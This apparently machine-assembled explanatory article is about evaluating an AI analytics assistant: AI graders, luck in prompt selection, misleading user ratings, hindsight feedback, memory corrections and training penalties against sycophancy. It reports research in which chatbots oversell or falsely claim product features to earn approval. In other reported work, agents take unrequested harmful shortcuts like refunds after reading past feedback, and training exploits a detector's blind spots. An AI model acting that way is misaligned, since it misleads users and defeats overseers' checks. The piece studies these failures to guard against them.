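Suppose the limit on wrong answers is 10%, and the grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If a system is exactly at the limit, the grader would flag 12.5% of its answers (0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5%). The team has to set its threshold for flagged answers somewhat lower than 12.5%, because it has only estimated the grader's error rates.

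This uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of the extra labels. Suppose experts have checked 400 random answers, of which 40 were wrong, and the AI grader has labelled 10,000 more. Feng and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the estimated wrong-answer rate. The 400 expert checks alone would give 1.5 points, so the grader makes the estimate less precise. If the grader flagged only 2% of correct answers by mistake, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and the grader would improve the estimate.

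Prediction-powered inference generally makes better use of the same labels, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Their method has the advantage of showing the team the AI grader's error rates, which helps the team decide whether to replace the grader. With either method, the team should not choose its sample size as if the grader's verdicts were true. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that this assumption makes a study look more powerful than it is, so researchers collect too few labels.

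### When the best version wins by luck

The calculations so far are for one new version. Suppose instead that a team writes 20 variants of a prompt, all of them exactly as accurate as the current one at 90%, and tests each on 50 questions. The highest of 20 independent values from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 4.2 points, the best variant would appear about 8 points better than it is:

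```
1.87 × 4.2  ≈  8 points
```

The bell curve slightly overstates the effect here because a score can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation gives 7 points. Either way, the team would see a score of 97% or 98% and might announce a large improvement when nothing had improved.

The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. But variants of one prompt usually get many of the same questions right and wrong, which makes leads due to chance smaller. If each pair of variants differed on 6% of the questions, the expected lead would be about 4.6 points, which is still larger than many real improvements.

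Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model produced four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instructions worse. With 16 test questions, the final score on them was 13–20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1–5 points.

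They found the same problem with GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. With 16 selection questions, its reported and real gains in percentage points were as follows:

| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

None of these tasks involved databases, but the effect comes from selecting on noisy scores, which analytics teams also do. It affects ratings too. If a team keeps the best-rated of 20 variants, that variant's approval rate will usually fall after launch, even if users' opinions haven't changed.

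To find out how much of a lead is real, the team should test both the winner and the current version on a held-back set of questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection questions, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small held-back set can expose a false 15-point gain but can't confirm a real 3-point one, which takes the few hundred questions calculated above.

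A company with fewer questions can make better use of them by splitting them repeatedly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, start with a final shortlist of versions and a pool of questions that weren't used to create it. They use one part of the pool to weight the versions by score and the other part to evaluate that weighting, then repeat this with different splits and average the results. The average estimates how well this way of choosing works on new questions, rather than how well the top version scored, which may partly reflect luck. In their experiments, reporting the top version's original score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

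A held-back set makes the reported gain more reliable but doesn't necessarily help the team find better versions. When Hu and Tang's loops had to confirm each winner on a separate half of the selection questions, final accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring a statistically significant gain at every step lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points on the task of sorting questions by type, because the loops rejected too many real improvements. A team can therefore explore variants fairly freely, as long as it applies the strict test before any variant reaches the staff.

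### When ratings and checked results disagree

If a new version gets better ratings but clearly makes more errors, the team should not launch it, though they may be able to keep part of it. For example, if the version combined a clearer layout with an instruction to leave out caveats, the team can keep the layout, restore the caveats and test again.

A version that makes fewer errors but gets lower ratings is harder to decide on. Anthropic's review step, which made answers more accurate but much slower, could have this effect, although the company doesn't report ratings for it. To find out why ratings fell, experts can read a random sample of the thumbs-down answers from both versions. If users are objecting to correct figures they dislike, or to caveats they need, the lower ratings are no reason to stop the launch. But if the new version often answers the wrong question, produces unreadable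 charts or asks for definitions that the company has already settled, users have found a fault that the accuracy check missed.

Lower ratings should also stop the launch if they show that people are abandoning the system for something worse. Suppose staff used to ask 1,000 questions a week, and the system answered 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The new version is right 95% of the time but so slow that staff ask only 600, and they get 570 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The company probably gets fewer wrong figures than before if staff take the other 400 questions to an analyst, but it may get more if they look up the numbers in an old spreadsheet.

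Repeated launches need another safeguard. In the test with 410 shared questions, a version that is really 2 points worse still has about a one in five chance of passing, and several such versions could pass in a year. The team should therefore also set a fixed limit on the wrong-answer rate and occasionally compare the current version with one from several months ago.

No rule based on these two measures will catch a fault that neither of them covers, as OpenAI discovered when it launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If experts feel uneasy about a version that passes, the team should write new test questions about whatever bothers them before it decides. Otherwise, it could use the following table, which assumes a margin of 3 percentage points:

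| Wrong answers in the check | Ratings | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly fewer | Higher or unchanged | Launch, then audit a sample of live answers. |
| Clearly fewer | Lower, because users dislike correct figures or necessary caveats | Launch, and explain the change to users. |
| Clearly fewer | Lower, because answers miss the point, or because staff are turning to worse sources | Hold the launch until the team has fixed the problem. |
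| The check rules out a 3-point rise | Higher | Launch if the wrong-answer rate is below the absolute ceiling. |
| The check rules out a 3-point rise | Unchanged | Keep the version that is cheaper or easier to maintain. |
| The check rules out a 3-point rise | Lower | Keep the current version. |
| The check is too small to rule out a 3-point rise | Higher, unchanged or lower | Check more answers before deciding. |
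| Clearly more | Higher | Reject the version, but retest any popular features that did not cause the errors. |
| Clearly more | Unchanged or lower | Reject the version. |

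## How can the ratings and the way they are used be improved?

A launch rule can limit the harm from misleading ratings, but it doesn't make the ratings less misleading. A company can also try to collect more informative ratings, or optimize less strongly for the ones it has.

### Asking once the outcome is known

A user who clicks thumbs-up seconds after reading a figure is predicting that the figure will serve them well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the answer itself influences this prediction, so a system can earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. They propose simulating what happens next and showing raters the result before they rate:

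```
immediate rating:  benefit the user expects after reading the answer
hindsight rating:  benefit according to a simulation that ignores the answer's claims
```

The system can't raise the second value by overselling. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its mistakes don't depend on what the system told the user.

The researchers tested this in a simulated online shop, where a chatbot helped customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see eight features of each product that the customer could not. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained small, now outdated models on 10,000 comparisons. The simulated customers made these comparisons either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

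The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For the model Llama 2 7B, the results were as follows, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online (scores new answers during training) | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
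| Online | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline (uses a fixed set of comparisons) | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, but none did. The pattern was similar in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. The method also worked, though slightly less well, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, with a true utility of 0.12 under online training.

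Liang and colleagues also had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the version trained on hindsight with the version trained on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference in their immediate ratings. Those ratings were significantly related to true utility for the hindsight version (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). Training on immediate ratings may therefore have made them less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts.

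Feedback given in hindsight can also miss problems that the user never discovers. In a failure case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper machine had them too. The purchase still had a utility of 0.81 by the researchers' measure.

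The general idea is easier to transfer to analytics than the simulation is. In the shop, the researchers knew every product's features. To simulate an audit of the figure of 70,000 active users, a model would need the correct figure, 65,000. Without information about the fraud filter, the simulated audit would confirm the error. If the company already has the correct figure, it can use it in a verified evaluation and doesn't need a simulated user's opinion.

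Checking answers against real outcomes is more promising. A company could store the metric, period and figure with each answer. When the finance team publishes a reconciled number, software could find earlier answers about the same metric and write to the people who received them: "On 7 October you were told 70,000. The reconciled figure is 65,000. Did you use the first number, and did the difference matter?" The comparison shows whether the answer was correct, so the user only has to report what they did with it. Asking users to rate the same answer again after 30 days would achieve much less, because a user who has learned nothing new has no reason to change the rating.

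Few answers would get this test. Suppose staff use 300 of 1,000 answers in a document or a decision, the company later reconciles 40 of those figures, and half of the users reply. If 10% of the answers were wrong, only about two of the 20 replies would concern an error. The sample would also be unusual, because companies reconcile revenue and headcount, which tend to have settled definitions, far more often than an estimate of why sign-ups fell. The quality of a decision is also weak evidence of whether the answer was right, because a manager can make a sensible decision with a wrong figure.

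The messages might still lead users to rate later answers more carefully. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones. Yet they later trusted the assistant that had made the false claims as much as other participants trusted a helpful one. The researchers suggest that people may need outside confirmation of an error before they doubt the system itself. A message from the finance team would provide that confirmation.

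### Asking about checks

A company can also replace the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating with two questions: "Was this useful?" and "Did you check the figure, and against what?" Users know whether an answer helped them, and they can report how they checked a figure more reliably than they can judge whether it is right. The company can then treat a positive rating from someone who compared the figure with a dashboard differently from one given by someone who only read the reply.

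Most people would have to answer "no" to the second question. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and recorded whether they hovered over its citations to see the web addresses. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. If users of an analytics system checked equally rarely, about 60 of 600 ratings would come from people who had checked.

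Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. If people mainly check figures they already doubt, the error rate among checked answers will be higher than the overall error rate. A team can use checked answers to find mistakes, but it still needs a random audit to estimate how common mistakes are. Some users will claim to have checked when they haven't. The system could record whether they opened the query, though users can open a query without understanding it.

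It may also help if someone other than the person who asked the question rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the asker's own misconceptions may strengthen the bias towards agreement. A colleague with no stake in the spring campaign could rate some of the answers about it, but may know just as little about fraudulent accounts, and each additional rater takes up working time.

### Do source notes improve judgement, or only trust?

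Better questions help only if users have something to check. Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's system summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results. Anthropic uses the footer described earlier, which lists the type of source, the age of the data and the owner. Its template also has fields for a confidence level and for whether a reviewing agent approved the query. The company says the footer helps readers judge how far to trust an answer, though it doesn't make the answer more correct, but gives no measurements of whether it helps them do so.

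The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable web sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Followed a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) |
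|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Sources helped participants follow more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But sources also made them more confident after wrong answers, and more than two thirds still followed those answers. Explanations made participants more likely to follow both correct and wrong answers, and nearly doubled the rating they gave a wrong answer's justification. A company that tested an explanatory note by its effect on ratings would probably keep it, even if it made staff more likely to believe wrong figures.

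Ding and colleagues found an even clearer effect on trust. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other participants' questions. They did trust answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

An analytics footer may well help less than the sources in Kim's experiment, because a manager who opens a table of logins won't find a note saying that it includes fraudulent accounts. Kim's sources were readable, mostly accurate web pages that could contradict the answer. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI system was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them, though more careful people may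 have been more likely to click.

Notes explaining the query itself have had some success. In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018), crowdworkers correctly judged 78.4% of explained queries as right or wrong, but they were working with web tables, which are much easier to read than a company's database. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), participants rated explanations and examples as more helpful for spotting query errors than for fixing them. That would be enough for a rating, since users need to notice the mistake but can leave the repair to the data team.

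Contradictions can also help users spot wrong answers. In Kim's experiment, three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants who received one of these answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who received a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. An analytics system could show conflicts by printing the nearest dashboard figure under its own, as in "70,000; dashboard for the previous week: 64,500". This is more useful than confirming that 70,000 appears in the source table. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, warns that finding a number in a source is poor evidence that the number means what the text claims.

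A team can test whether its own footer helps staff catch errors by giving them 20 prepared answers, five of them wrong, and showing the footer to only half of them. Everyone then says which answers they would forward to their manager. If the staff who see the footer forward just as many wrong answers as the others, it isn't helping them catch errors, however much they like it.

### Treating corrections as claims

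Users who object to an answer can also be wrong. Suppose the system correctly reports 65,000 active users and a sales manager replies, "That's wrong, we count everyone who logs in." If the system saves the manager's definition as fact, the next colleague who asks gets 70,000. That colleague will probably accept the number, and later users may too. The data team then has a mistaken correction and a series of thumbs-up ratings that seem to confirm it.

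OpenAI's system makes it easy to save memories. Xu and colleagues show a prompt to save two "learnings" under the heading "ChatGPT Top-level Metrics", followed by the confirmation "Saved to global memory". Users can also create and edit memories by hand. Memory can make the system much faster. In one example, it took 1 minute 22 seconds on a question about daily users, whereas it had worked for more than 22 minutes without memory.

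At Anthropic, a correction is only a proposed edit until the person who owns the subject area accepts it. The change then reaches Slack, the dashboards and the company's other tools automatically. This review slows corrections down, and it works only if the owner checks each one. Checking 30 corrections a week at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the owner instead approves plausible drafts without running the query, the sales manager's mistake becomes official.

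Research on agents with memory suggests that the danger is real, although none of the experiments involved company data. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent that stored its own faulty work repeated the errors in later tasks. When the researchers put errors into a driving agent's initial memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to that memory afterwards.

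*MemDoctor* (2026) followed planted errors through an agent's memory. Distorted values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model diagnosed these failures without access to the outcome, it detected no error in two thirds of them. A source note can't expose this kind of error, because it would point to a real record that supports the wrong figure.

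Keeping the evidence behind each memory helps somewhat. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined regressions, meaning tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of them to a stored item the agent had followed, usually a wrong one. Linking every stored lesson to the task it came from, so that the agent could look up the task and revise the lesson, reduced the regression rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. In analytics, a memory could record who made the correction, when, and which query prompted it.

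A company can also handle corrections about a user's preferences differently from corrections about what a metric means. If a user wants bar charts or weeks that start on Sunday, the system can save that for them immediately. A correction to a metric's meaning should go to the metric's owner, even if the user wants it saved only for themselves. Otherwise, two managers may bring different user counts to the same meeting. Until the owner decides, the system can keep using the agreed definition and mention the dispute, as in "65,000, excluding fraudulent accounts; a colleague has questioned this definition."

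The system should not store user ratings of past answers as guidance for future ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents records of past actions and the feedback they had received, then a new request. In one scenario, refunds had earned good feedback, so a customer-service agent offered a refund that nobody had asked for. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models took such harmful shortcuts more than 60% of the time, but never did so without the records. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the agents, so the rate is not a good estimate for ordinary use. But the behavior appeared without any change to the model parameters, so an analytics system could start pursuing good ratings just from reading about old ones.

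### Penalising agreement during training

A company that does train on ratings can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false assumption:

```
corrected reward  =  r − λ·A,    where λ = max{ 0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β }
```

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false assumption and 0 if it corrects it. As before, r is the original reward, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are average training weights, now for agreeing and correcting answers respectively. The researchers prove that this method changes the trained system least of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement. Calculating λ for every question would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty that applies to all questions with false assumptions and prevents agreement from increasing on average.

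The same algebra works for confident guesses. In the earlier example with β = 5, training raised the share of guesses on a hard question from 30% to 64%. A penalty of ln(30.5/7.4)/5, or 0.283, would keep the share at 30%. This penalty is equal to the gap in approval between a guess and a qualified answer. The system would still give as many wrong figures as it did before training.

The penalty requires a detector that recognises the behaviour reliably. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is often implicit, that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training may exploit them. Suppose the detector misses one in five guesses, perhaps those that begin "based on the latest data". The weighting formula then gives these shares of all answers:

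| | Before training | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the detector finds | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| Guesses the detector misses | 6% | 21% | 52% |
| **All guesses** | **30%** | **41%** | **64%** |

At β = 10, a team that monitored the system with the same detector would think that guessing had halved, when in fact it had more than doubled. Experts therefore need to read a sample of the answers that the detector passed.

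Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find signs of sycophancy in the reward model, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. This reduced sycophantic behaviour in several openly available language models. For analytics, the harder part may be knowing that an assumption is false. A detector can't identify a false assumption in "why did active users fall?" without the correct figures.

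### Limiting how far the system moves

A company without a good detector can optimise less by choosing a lower β, which limits how far training moves the system from the original model. At β = 1, the share of guesses in the example would rise from 30% to 36%, rather than to 64%. However, a lower β limits good changes as well as bad ones. If users reward clearer explanations, the system will also more slowly learn to write them.

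The limit also has to be measured from a fixed starting point. Suppose the company trains five times at β = 1 on the same reward, and each time measures the distance from the latest version. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^r, so five rounds multiply it by e^(5r), apart from rescaling. The share of guesses ends at 64%, the same as if the company had trained once at β = 5, even though each update would have looked cautious on its own.

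Teams that only edit prompts have no β to adjust, but they can limit how many variants they try before collecting new evidence. They can also run each candidate and one fixed older version on the same questions, and count how many of the older version's answers lose their caveats in the candidate. An expert can then read those answers before launch.

### Using complaints to find errors

The easiest change is to use ratings to decide which answers to investigate, rather than which version to choose. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers and 100 errors, an expert would find 11 errors by checking all 20 answers with a thumbs-down. Checking 50 random answers from the other 980 would find only four or five more, but most of these would be silent errors, which complaints can't reveal. The team needs both checks, and it can judge each repair by whether the answers are now correct.

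This approach fails if the number of complaints becomes a target again. It would be safer to report how many complaints the team investigated, how many revealed a real error and how quickly it fixed them. These numbers also need occasional checking, because a team can improve its record by investigating only the easy complaints.
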